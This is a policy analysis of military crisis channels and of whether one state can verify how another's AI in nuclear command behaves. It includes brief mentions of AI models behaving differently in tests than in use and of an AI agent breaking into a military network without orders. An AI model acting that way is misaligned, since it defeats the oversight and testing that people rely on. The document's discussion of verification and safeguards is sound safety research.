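The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972. It is binding, and the U.S. State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas* (1972) records that it entered into force the same day. The Federation of American Scientists lists its main rules. Ships must not simulate attacks on the other side's vessels, and ships on surveillance must keep a safe distance. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two navies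 send complaints through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

Pedrozo reports second-hand that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Relations were improving at the time, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop. The early 1980s are a better test because relations were much worse. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He also said that the Soviets dropped some kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them at the annual meeting (Winkler 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

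Senior US officers considered postponing the 1980 annual review in Moscow. The Soviet Union had just invaded Afghanistan, and the US Navy had accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the rules six times in eight days around the landing ship *Harlan County*. M. J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued that the Soviets could treat a postponement as a breach, and that the review was the proper place to seek redress. The American delegation went but refused the more lavish entertainment, and its Soviet hosts repeatedly pointed out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

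The U.S. and Russian navies were still holding consultations under the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in July 2019, five years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019). The rules have not prevented every collision. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American drone, which came down in the Black Sea. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, even though the United States was arming Ukraine in its war with Russia.

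### Notices of missile launches

In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff work around the clock and exchange standard notices, so leaders need not be involved. Arms treaties accounted for most of the notices. Under New START alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 in 12 years, or about six a day.

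A binding agreement of May 1988 requires the United States and Russia to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice must include the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. When Russia stopped its New START notices in 2023, it said it would continue to give launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

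In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said it had sent Washington an automatic warning through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief advance notice. The 1988 launch notification agreement does not cover missiles of that range. Russia presumably sent the notice because American satellites would detect the launch and it did not want the missile mistaken for the start of a nuclear attack.

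A launch notice is credible because the other side can check it. When Russia announces a launch, American sensors show whether the missile leaves from the announced place and flies towards the announced area.

A notice must also reach the people watching the screens. Norway told Moscow in advance about the research rocket it launched in January 1995, but nobody passed the message to Russia's radar crews, and the launch alarmed them. The 1988 agreement would not have helped because it covers only American and Russian missiles.

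### Shared warning centres

At the end of 1999, officials worried that computers would misread the year 2000 and that a warning system might falsely report an attack. The United States and Russia set up a temporary centre in Colorado Springs under an arrangement between their defence ministries. The *Los Angeles Times*' *U.S., Russia Watch Skies, Side by Side* (2000) describes each shift as three American officers, three Russian officers and two translators. They watched American warning data and had a secure telephone line to Moscow.

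For each launch with a range of at least 500 kilometres, the Americans would share seven facts, including the time, launch point, direction and expected impact point. Russia provided no electronic data, though its officers could supply information by telephone. Some analysts thought Moscow wanted to hide how far its warning system had decayed.

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on the joint centre in September 1998, but Russia withdrew the following March when NATO began bombing Yugoslavia. The United States persuaded it to return that September, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Joint Russian-U.S. Military Effort Reflects Ongoing Tensions* (2000). Over the new year, the centre detected three short-range Russian missiles fired at Chechnya and recorded no false alarms. It showed that officers from both countries could work together in one room, but they never had to settle a disputed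 warning.

On 4 June 2000 Russia and the United States signed an agreement to open a permanent centre in Moscow. Its stated purpose was to prevent a missile launch caused by "false warning" (American Presidency Project, *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center*, 2000). The agreement took effect that year, but the centre never opened.

The immediate obstacles to building the centre were mundane. Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on imported equipment and accept liability for the construction work, a Pentagon official said in an early report that Fox News (2015) later reposted. A leaked cable, the U.S. State Department's *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting* (2008), shows lawyers still working on liability eight years after the signing. Governments that urgently wanted the centre could probably have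 settled the tax dispute sooner. The agreement stayed in force because it was legally binding, but that was not enough to get the centre finished.

In The Christian Science Monitor's *US and Russia nukes*, former missile launch officer Bruce Blair estimates that the American and Russian systems would perform 20% to 70% better sharing data than working alone. Russian radars covered parts of the Middle East, for example, so together the two countries could have detected a third country's attack more reliably.

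A government's reassurance about its own missiles is weaker evidence, because an attacker would have a reason to lie. Suppose an alarm in a crisis has a 50% chance of being real, as in the earlier example, and the other government then denies attacking. An innocent government would always deny it. If an attacker would also deny it nine times out of ten, the chance of an attack falls only to 47%, compared with 9% if an attacker would deny it one time in ten.

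### American and Chinese military channels

The United States and China have several channels on paper. They agreed on a hotline between leaders in April 1998, and a telephone link between their defence ministries followed ten years later. Their binding Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 provides for regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air. Redden and Saunders (2012) explain in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* that it is vaguer than the Soviet-American agreement and has no detailed rules.

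On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days after their emergency landing. Contacts between the two armed forces stopped for more than a year, although officials discussed the collision that September and December at meetings under the maritime agreement.

Redden and Saunders argue that better rules would not have prevented such encounters. The Soviet and American navies both sailed worldwide and spied on each other, so both gained from making their encounters safer. China wants to end American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, and uses risky manoeuvres to discourage it. A rule that makes the encounters safer also makes it easier for the Americans to continue their surveillance.

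Another problem is that some incidents involve non-naval vessels. In 2009, two Chinese cargo ships stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and forced it to brake to avoid a collision. Pedrozo notes that civilian vessels and law-enforcement agencies were responsible for most of the harassment from 2005 to 2009, and that a navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered them.

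In 2014 the US and Chinese defence ministries signed two memoranda, neither legally binding. One provides for voluntary notice of major military activities, such as new defence policies and exercises. The other sets rules for encounters between warships, and the two sides added rules for aircraft in 2015. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, a separate Incidents at Sea agreement with China seems hardly necessary because these and earlier understandings already contain the mechanisms that worked with Moscow.

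US memoranda with China have produced much worse results than US arrangements with Moscow. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. China disputes the American account and blames the surveillance flights. Even if the count is somewhat inflated, the memoranda did not settle what the two air forces could do near each other.

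China has also cut off talks to punish the United States over other matters. In August 2022 it cancelled the annual defence policy talks, the maritime safety meetings and a planned call between regional commanders after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. These contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023.

The telephone link failed in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, blames Beijing's decision-making process. Chinese officials will not talk to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, she writes, "which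 may take days if not longer".

Her explanation fits the case, though China may also have refused the call to show its anger. Either way, an American officer asking whether a Chinese system had malfunctioned would probably not get an answer within the half hour a missile takes to arrive.

In July 2024 China broke off nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026). This time military contacts continued. In September China notified the United States before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific, and two months later in Lima Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing seems willing to issue a single warning or statement when it sees an advantage, but not to continue regular talks during a dispute.

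### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan set up a hotline after their 1971 war between their directors-general of military operations, who run each army's operations. Officers normally use it every week, though no treaty requires this. In 2004 the two countries agreed on a second line, between their foreign ministries, but Miller cites a source that calls it moribund.

Several of the other arrangements between India and Pakistan are binding. A 1991 agreement requires each to give notice of large military exercises near the border. Since 2005 they have also had to announce ballistic missile tests at least three days ahead. A 1988 agreement forbids attacks on nuclear facilities, and the two governments exchange lists of these facilities every 1 January. They did so in 2026, less than eight months after they had fought each other.

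In March 2022, India mistakenly fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which landed in Pakistan. The two armies had a working hotline that officers used regularly, but India did not use it to warn Pakistan of the embarrassing accident, and admitted it publicly only two days later. The two countries' agreement on missile tests did not apply because it does not cover cruise missiles.

India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India's director-general of military operations said he contacted his Pakistani counterpart after the first strikes to explain them, but that Pakistan rebuffed him and promised a severe response. His counterpart called on the afternoon of 10 May, and the two officers agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. They spoke again two days later to keep the ceasefire going.

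American officials had been telephoning both governments before that call. Donald Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India insists that the two armies arranged it directly. In either case, the hotline let two officers with authority over the troops agree on an hour to stop shooting. It did not prevent the fighting, and a call would have taken too long to clarify what an incoming missile carried.

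### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document, last updated in 2011, is politically rather than legally binding. It requires Russia, the United States, Canada and the countries of Europe to exchange data on their forces every year and to announce large exercises. A country can also demand an explanation of another's unusual military activity, and the reply is due within 48 hours.

In February 2022, as Russian troops gathered near its border, Ukraine demanded an explanation from Russia under the Vienna Document and said it received no answer. Russia invaded less than two weeks later, and in 2023 it announced that it would stop sharing information about its forces under the document. A government preparing an invasion has good reason to hide it, so this failure is weak evidence of how such exchanges work between states that want to avoid war. Still, Russia's silence gave other governments a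 further reason to suspect an attack.

### Which channels did governments use?

| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Regular traffic | Who runs it | Record when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington hotline | Yes | Mainly test messages | Leaders and their staff | Used in 1967, but not for the worst moment of 1973 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yes | Complaints and annual meetings | Navies | Meetings continued after the invasion of Afghanistan |
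| US-Russian launch notices | Yes | Before each long-range launch | US diplomats, Russian military | Russia promised to continue them in 2023 |
| Permanent US-Russian warning centre | Yes | None | Armed forces, as planned | Never opened |
| US-China maritime agreement | Yes | Periodic meetings | Armed forces | Met after the 2001 collision; China cancelled meetings in 2022 |
| US-China memoranda of 2014 | No | Some notices and reviews | Defence ministries | Risky intercepts increased |
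| India-Pakistan military hotline | No | Weekly contact | Armies | Arranged the 2025 ceasefire; unused after the 2022 accident |
| Vienna Document | No | Annual data | Governments and armed forces | No Russian answer in 2022; no Russian data since 2023 |

Whether an arrangement was legally binding does not distinguish those that worked from those that failed. The United States and Russia never opened the warning centre they had a binding agreement to build, while Indian and Pakistani officers arranged a ceasefire over a hotline that no treaty requires.

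Routine use seems to matter more. Officers who talk every week know who will answer, and a call does not look like a sign of panic. American and Russian officers used their line for air operations over Syria as often as ten or twelve times a day in 2017, according to press reports that Miller cites. But frequent use does not guarantee honest or accurate answers. In February 2018, Russian officers used the line to tell the Americans that an armed force advancing on a US position in Syria was not theirs. American aircraft then bombed the force, killing Russian mercenaries.

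The Incidents at Sea Agreement worked better because the American and Soviet navies ran it themselves. Both wanted to keep their ships safe and could change their own orders. Military control has helped less with China, whose officers need political approval before they can discuss a crisis. The agreement's narrow scope also helped, because the American and Soviet navies could agree on how closely to pass without agreeing on why their ships were there. That is harder for China and the United States, whose main dispute is over the presence of the American ships.

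These conditions partly explain why some arrangements are insulated from politics. The Pentagon kept the 1980 naval review because it expected to benefit from it. China could cancel the maritime talks in 2022 with little immediate harm to itself, since American ships and aircraft bore much of the risk that the talks were meant to reduce. The Moscow-Washington hotline had a broad scope and little routine traffic, but the leaders still used it in 1967 because both wanted to avoid a war with each other.

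The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 does poorly on this test so far. Neither government has publicly named a military operator, described any routine traffic or set a narrow scope. The channel also depends on the Chinese government, which has cut off contacts over Taiwan and refused a call about a balloon.

A report of an AI failure would be harder to believe than a missile notice, because the other side could not compare it with anything its own sensors had detected. The government sending it would have to admit a fault in a secret system, and India's silence in 2022 shows how reluctant a state can be to admit a fault, even when a missile has already landed. A channel for such reports could be more useful for incidents that unfold over hours or days, such as an AI agent breaking into a military network without orders, because the other government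 would have time to examine the intrusion and check the explanation against the evidence.

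## Can one state check how another's AI behaves?

With today's methods, one state cannot check how another's AI will behave in a nuclear crisis, though it can check some of the people, procedures and wiring around that AI. Nuclear verification works because weapons and nuclear material are physical objects that inspectors can count and measure. A program that assesses missile warnings, however, is a file that its owner can copy or alter without any outward sign.

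Governments have said almost nothing in public about how one state could check the behavior of another's AI. TechRadar notes that neither the United States nor China has explained how compliance with the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would be monitored. The Arms Control Association finds no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to implement or enforce human control.

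### What nuclear inspectors count and see

Nuclear verification usually starts with a declaration. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they have and where they keep it. Inspectors then visit those sites, measure the material, compare each plant's layout with its design, and watch for unreported movements. The United States and Russia did much the same for missiles under several treaties, as Baker describes. Each reported the number, type and location of its weapons, and the other checked the report against satellite images, inspections and radar tracks of test flights.

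The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted, with little disruption to the missile base. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) contrast this with AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Trained experts from rival countries can repeat a physical measurement and judge it by the same standard, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will do harm.

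Baker found no known major failure by the strongest inspection system for each kind of nuclear agreement, but earlier, weaker systems repeatedly missed sites that nobody had declared. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting the facilities it had reported, and governments then greatly strengthened the inspections. Undeclared AI would be even harder to find, because a secret uranium plant needs buildings, equipment and a supply of uranium, while a second copy of a warning program needs only a computer to run on.

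The United States and the Soviet Union also accepted inspection in steps, first for intermediate-range missiles and later for the long-range missiles that mattered more to them.

How much checking is enough has always been partly a political question. In the test-ban talks of 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were judgments about how much doubt a government could tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which required intrusive inspection.

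### Why software escapes these methods

Satellite photographs of a command bunker do not show which program is running inside. The staff could replace the declared program overnight and restore it before an inspector arrived, much as a missile crew under the detargeting pledge could have restored its targets after an inspector's visit.

Inspecting the hardware also reveals little, because a server that sorts radar tracks could, with different software, recommend a strike or send an order. Fujimoto and Benz compare this problem to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. They attribute this to the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the fact that most biological research has both peaceful and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify,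 because software is intangible and developers change it quickly.

Inspection would also expose the system to attack. Baker thinks states could learn to accept the loss of secrecy that AI inspection involves, since Washington and Moscow once agreed to tell each other where their nuclear bases were. But he is writing about data centres that train AI models, and inspecting a warning system would be much riskier. A rival with a copy of the model could search for radar or infrared signals that the model misreads, and an inspector with access to the computers could plant malicious code. Either would give the rival a way to hide a real attack or fake one.

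An inspector who sees two officers at a console cannot tell whether they are judging the evidence or just approving the recommendation on the screen. Even if every nuclear-armed state declared that humans were in control, there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments", according to an article in War on the Rocks.

A government that wants to check its rival's promise also has to decide what to check. It could try to confirm that a system lacks a certain function, that people follow a certain procedure, or that a model gives reliable answers. Evidence for one of these claims is of little use in judging the others.

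### Can a state show that a function is absent?

Suppose a state declares that no computer program can send a launch order. To verify this from the software, an inspector would have to read all the code, confirm that the system runs this code, and rule out a second system. A forbidden function may also stay inactive until it receives an input the inspector never tries.

Reading the code helps even less if the program is a neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to translate a network's internal numbers into parts that people can understand. Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all AI experts would accept.

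A promise that an AI system lacks a certain function is easiest to verify when it concerns physical connections, because wiring is easier to check than code. If no cable or radio link connects the analysis computers to the launch circuit, no program on those computers can launch a missile, whatever its code.

Inspectors can check for a physical gap between an AI program and launch systems, but this method does not work for warning. A program that filters or summarises sensor data must be connected to receive the data and pass on a result, so inspectors would have to establish what the program does with the data.

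### Can a state show that people follow a procedure?

A state might declare that an officer compares every alarm with the raw sensor data before passing it on. Records of ordinary shifts would be poor evidence of this, because an officer who checks carefully and one who doesn't look at all would both approve 1,000 correct assessments in a row, and would act differently only when the AI was wrong.

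To tell them apart, a state would have to insert false alarms into exercises without warning the crews. If officers caught 18 of 20, their estimated success rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. A rival that could trust this result would learn something from it, but would also learn how often officers might mistake a fake attack for a real one. That gives the state a strong reason to keep the result secret.

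Exercises are also limited because officers who suspect a drill may be more sceptical than they would be in a real crisis, when they fear their country could lose its missiles if they delay.

### How many tests would show that a model is reliable?

Testing a model resembles testing any other component, and the mathematics is simple. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, testers need enough trials that such a model would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

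0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million.

| Test result | Failure rates it rules out with 95% confidence |
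|---|---|
| 300 trials, no failures | Above 1% |
| 3,000 trials, no failures | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 trials, no failures | Above 0.01% |
| 30,000 trials, one failure | Above 0.016% |
| 30,000 trials made of 300 scenarios, each repeated 100 times with the same result | Above 1% |

A computer that spent a minute on each simulated alarm would finish 30,000 in three weeks. If officers took part and each trial lasted an hour, the tests would take almost three and a half years, running day and night. They would have to start again after a significant change to the software, because the results apply to the old version.

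A failure rate of one in 10,000 also means little unless someone specifies what is being counted. A program that assesses the sensor data every minute would fail about once a week at that rate. If it ran only when an alarm sounded, and alarms came every three years, it would fail about once every 30,000 years.

Independence is hard to achieve, as the last row of the table shows. The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, described earlier, collected about 380,000 answers from only 151 scenarios. If a model had always responded the same way to every version of a scenario, those answers would have amounted to 151 trials, and even a perfect record would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2%. The models' responses did vary between versions, so the answers carried more information than that, but much less than 380,000 separate crises would have.

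The tests may also not represent a real crisis. Suppose that only 1% of the 30,000 trials resemble one. Those 300 trials rule out only crisis failure rates above 1%. A model that failed in one crisis alarm out of 100, and never at any other time, would still have an overall failure rate of one in 10,000.

Such failures are hard to find in peacetime. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe military AI as brittle, meaning that its performance can drop sharply in conditions its training did not cover, even when the change would seem irrelevant to a person. In their example, developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. The weapon could fail in the tropics, and adjusting it to pass the European tests would make that failure more likely. A nuclear warning model would face a similar change in wartime, when jamming, damaged satellites and conventional missiles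 could produce data unlike anything in its tests.

Random trials would also probably miss the rare inputs that an enemy could find and use to fool the model, and models can behave differently in tests than in use.

Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no current method can verify whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation. That is fair if it means that no method can prove a model safe. Tests are much better at showing that a model is unsafe, since one bad answer in a realistic scenario is enough to reveal a problem, and a government has every reason to run them for its own protection. A rival would gain less from these tests, because the government will not hand over a list of the inputs on which its warning system fails, and without those details the rival has only the government's word.

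### What could a state check?

If a rival cannot verify the model, it can still look at what surrounds it.

| Method | What it would show | What it would reveal | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and training rules | What officers should do | Little, if the owner chooses the wording | Usable now, but existing texts say little about AI |
| Exercises | Response times and whether people take part | Readiness and routines | States already watch exercises; AI adds new questions |
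| Staffing | Whether there are enough people to do the checks | Shift patterns and key personnel | Usable now, but weak evidence |
| Physical separation of launch circuits | That analysis software cannot send an order at one site on one day | Layout and weak points | Components exist; no known inspections between rivals |
| Demonstration on non-operational equipment | That a design can require human approval | Displays, timing and perhaps flaws | Technically possible; few precedents |
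| Cryptographic commitment to software | That a file disclosed later is the one its owner committed to | Almost nothing, except when the software changes | Mathematics mature; link to the running system is not |
| Intelligence | Possibly a secret system or a change of practice | Only what the spying state can find | Long practice; uncertain against small software |
| Whistle-blowers | Violations that insiders know about | Whatever the insider discloses | Civilian precedents; scarcely usable between nuclear rivals |

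**Doctrine, exercises and staffing.** Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that the military effects of AI depend less on any individual model than on how a force fits it into training, doctrine and routine. If that is right, a rival may learn more from what an officer school teaches than from a few lines of code. A state that secretly planned to do without its officers would waste effort by teaching them to question the computer, and the lessons might make them harder to bypass.

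Organisations also change slowly. Perry World House expects militaries to take years to absorb new AI, so evidence about their habits would stay useful longer than evidence about a model that engineers may replace next month.

Exercises provide some evidence of what people do as well as what the rules require. If the gap between a simulated alarm and the first movement of forces fell from several minutes to a few seconds, outsiders could reasonably suspect that a machine had taken over a step. An unchanged gap would prove little, because a state can deliberately slow down an exercise. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* recommends revisiting the notices states give of exercises that involve autonomous systems. With notice, the other side's analysts would at least know when to watch.

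Staffing is the weakest evidence of the three. If nobody is on duty at a warning centre at night, the state has plainly automated some of the work there, but a fully staffed centre shows only that people are present.

Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* lists several possible safeguards without saying who proposed them. One is to keep launch systems off any network that runs analytical AI. Another is to send intelligence to command centres through "data diodes", which let data pass in only one direction. A human operator would have to act on the information, and a launch would also need two mechanical keys.

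An inspector could check such an arrangement by tracing cables and testing whether a signal gets through. This check comes closest to the neutron measurement on the Soviet missiles, since engineers from both countries could repeat it and get the same result. But the inspector would learn which links to cut or tap in a war. The result would also apply only to one site on one day. A state could install a hidden connection afterwards, although installing one at every launch centre would take more work than changing a setting.

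A data diode also does nothing to correct a false assessment that passes through it.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. A firebreak made of switches and keys could be inspected as described above, but one made of software would be as hard to verify as the system it was meant to restrain.

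A government could demonstrate its system by building a copy of the console in a neutral building, feeding in simulated data and letting foreign officers watch. The officers could see whether the system waits for approval and whether the operator can look at the raw radar tracks, but not whether the real console works the same way. Such a demonstration would be most useful for settling what a phrase like "human control" means in practice, because that does not require an exact copy.

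Two rival states might come to trust the same software if they built it together. A team at the China Institute of Atomic Energy has developed an AI system to help inspect nuclear warheads. According to South China Morning Post's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025), the team says that the inspecting and the inspected country could write, train and verify the program together, then seal it before use. Both sides would then know what was in it. This approach would not work for early-warning software, because no state would let its rival help write it.

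**Cryptographic commitments.** A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to find another file that produces the same string. A state could add a secret random number to its warning software, compute the string and give it to its rival. The rival could not work out the software from the string, and the random number would stop it from testing guesses. If a dispute arose years later, the state could disclose the software and the number, and the rival could recompute the string to confirm that the software was the original.

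More advanced cryptography can prove that something happened without disclosing the file. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that an outside party can already receive such a proof without learning anything about a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In principle, a state could prove that a model it had committed to passed an agreed set of tests. But Dong also writes that verifiable safety is at an early stage and that its benchmarks and tools are unsettled.

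The state would still have to show that the software it committed to is what runs in the bunker. The computer itself would have to report what it is running, and neither side would trust a chip that the other had made. Each update would also need a new commitment, so the rival would learn how often the warning software was changing. It might grow nervous if the changes became frequent during a crisis.

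**Intelligence and whistle-blowers.** Spies and intercepted messages are the only methods in the table that can uncover a secret programme when the state running it refuses to show anything. Their value depends partly on how many people know the secret. If each person independently has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, the chance that at least one does so within a year is 95% with 300 people and 11% with 12. The lower figure is about the level at which restraint became worthwhile in the earlier example of two states tempted to cheat.

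Assuming 1% is generous for nuclear command. Its staff go through strict vetting, and telling a foreign government its secrets is treason. If each insider had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret, about 118 people would have to know it for the chance of a leak to reach the same 11%. But a small team could write a program that skips human approval.

Hacking is the most direct and most dangerous way to find out what the software does. A state that discovered an intruder in its early-warning computers could not easily tell whether the intruder was checking a promise or preparing an attack.

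### What does recent research on AI verification offer?

Since 2023, a small field of research has developed on how to check agreements on AI, mainly the most powerful civilian AI. The most detailed technical survey among the sources used here is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND that draws on existing studies and 18 expert interviews. It covers AI development and use that occupy thousands of advanced chips for months.

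The paper divides verification into two tasks, confirming that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and confirming that nobody is secretly using large numbers of chips. A cheater will choose whichever route carries the lowest chance of detection, so the arrangement is only as reliable as its weakest check.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- Security features inside the chips could record what they compute.
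- Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data that passes and compare it with the declared work.
- Sensors could measure power use or similar signals, to show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.
- Whistle-blower programmes could let employees report violations confidentially.
- Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
- Intelligence agencies could continue their own collection.

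The three layers that rely on people are the most ready, though their effectiveness is unclear. The other three need considerable research, and until then a determined state could probably get around them. Baker and colleagues think that, with that research, states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI with confidence.

Most of this would not carry over to nuclear command, because the relevant software needs too few chips. A program that classifies missile plumes may run on a handful, and even a large language model needs far fewer chips to answer questions for one command post than it needed for training. Baker and colleagues say that small-scale use could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error, and that too few people would know about it for whistle-blowers or interviews to be reliable. Only the chip features and the devices on the cables might work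 at that scale, but these layers would also put foreign-approved equipment closest to the data.

The methods could still help at an earlier stage. If a state trained a very large model for military planning, a verifier might be able to confirm how much computing the training used and what tests the model passed. But after training, engineers could adapt a copy and install it in a command centre using too few chips for anyone to notice.

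Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful for a different reason. They accept that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet but argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often take their place. That is plausible for commercial data centres. In nuclear command, however, physical access is what governments are least willing to grant, so verification would have to rely on technology that is not ready.

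Rivals could develop verification tools together without opening any command system. The 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* examines whether joint research would leak secrets or advance dangerous capabilities, and finds that verification may be a suitable subject. Dong likewise wants scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to build these tools now instead of waiting for governments to trust each other. Perry World House adds that testing standards for AI are already partly public because much of it comes from private companies. Negotiators could cite those standards more easily than the rules of a classified programme.

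### Is openness without proof worth having?

Some experts doubt that one state can check how another's AI behaves. Su and colleagues quote the view that promises of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and rules. They agree that such promises may not be meaningful safeguards without working definitions, accountability and technical standards.

The case for openness does not depend on verification, though. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* acknowledges that the steps the United States and China announced in September 2026 include no verification or enforcement. It judges them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, and argues that by this standard well-defined communication between rivals is often better than none. It also warns that negotiating such measures can become an end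 in itself.

Some of the benefit comes from steps a state takes at home. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) urges every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use, for example through internal "fail-safe" reviews. Such reviews need no negotiation, treaty or verification. Su and colleagues propose that they cover technical failures of AI models and threats to information security. A review that found a dangerous shortcut in Russia's warning software would make Americans safer even if Moscow never mentioned it.

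Reassuring a rival is harder, because a government can easily make a promise it doesn't intend to keep. A detailed declaration proves nothing when it is issued, but it helps because the rival's intelligence services can test it. For example, a government might declare that two officers at every warning centre compare each alarm with the raw radar data. A defector, an intercepted training manual or an unusually fast exercise could contradict that claim, whereas almost anything a satellite or a spy might find would be compatible with "humans remain in control".

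Fujimoto and Benz report the common objection that openness may reveal weaknesses an enemy can exploit. This risk depends heavily on what a state discloses. Telling a rival that a second officer checks the radar data does not help it deceive the radar, but showing it the model that reads the data might. Governments can therefore say much more about their officers' duties than about their software before they put their warning systems at risk.

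## What more precise understandings have been proposed?

Experts in the United States and China have proposed that the two governments define human control, stop AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own, and warn each other quickly when a military AI goes wrong. These proposals go well beyond the Lima sentence, but few include wording that two presidents could sign, and they cover early warning in the least detail.

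Much of this work comes from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, a series of unofficial talks that had reached 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*). In September 2026, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published some of the most direct proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A week later, neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed them.

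### A shared definition of human control

Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Otherwise, as The Straits Times summarises his concern, both could use the same language to justify different levels of machine autonomy.

Jiang (2026), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, offers a broader definition than most American ones. He writes that the aim is to stop "other people or machines" from making unauthorised decisions, so that national leaders keep absolute control. On this view, a missile launch by a colonel acting without orders would break the rule, and so would a launch caused by a faulty program. The American pledges mainly concern whether a person or a machine decides.

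The experts have not closed this gap. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, they built parallel glossaries in which each side explained its own usage. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) adds that the two sides had not finalised a common glossary, and that the American terminology did not include "meaningful human control".

A definition of human control would prevent a government from counting a ten-second approval as control. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in a reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, warns that the human role is often only "formal approval or symbolic oversight". He would require a human in or on the loop for nuclear command, but would let some intelligence and surveillance systems run without one if people could later trace what the systems had done. Some of those systems supply strategic warning,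 so a definition like Sun's could require human control of the launch decision but let machines produce the evidence for it on their own.

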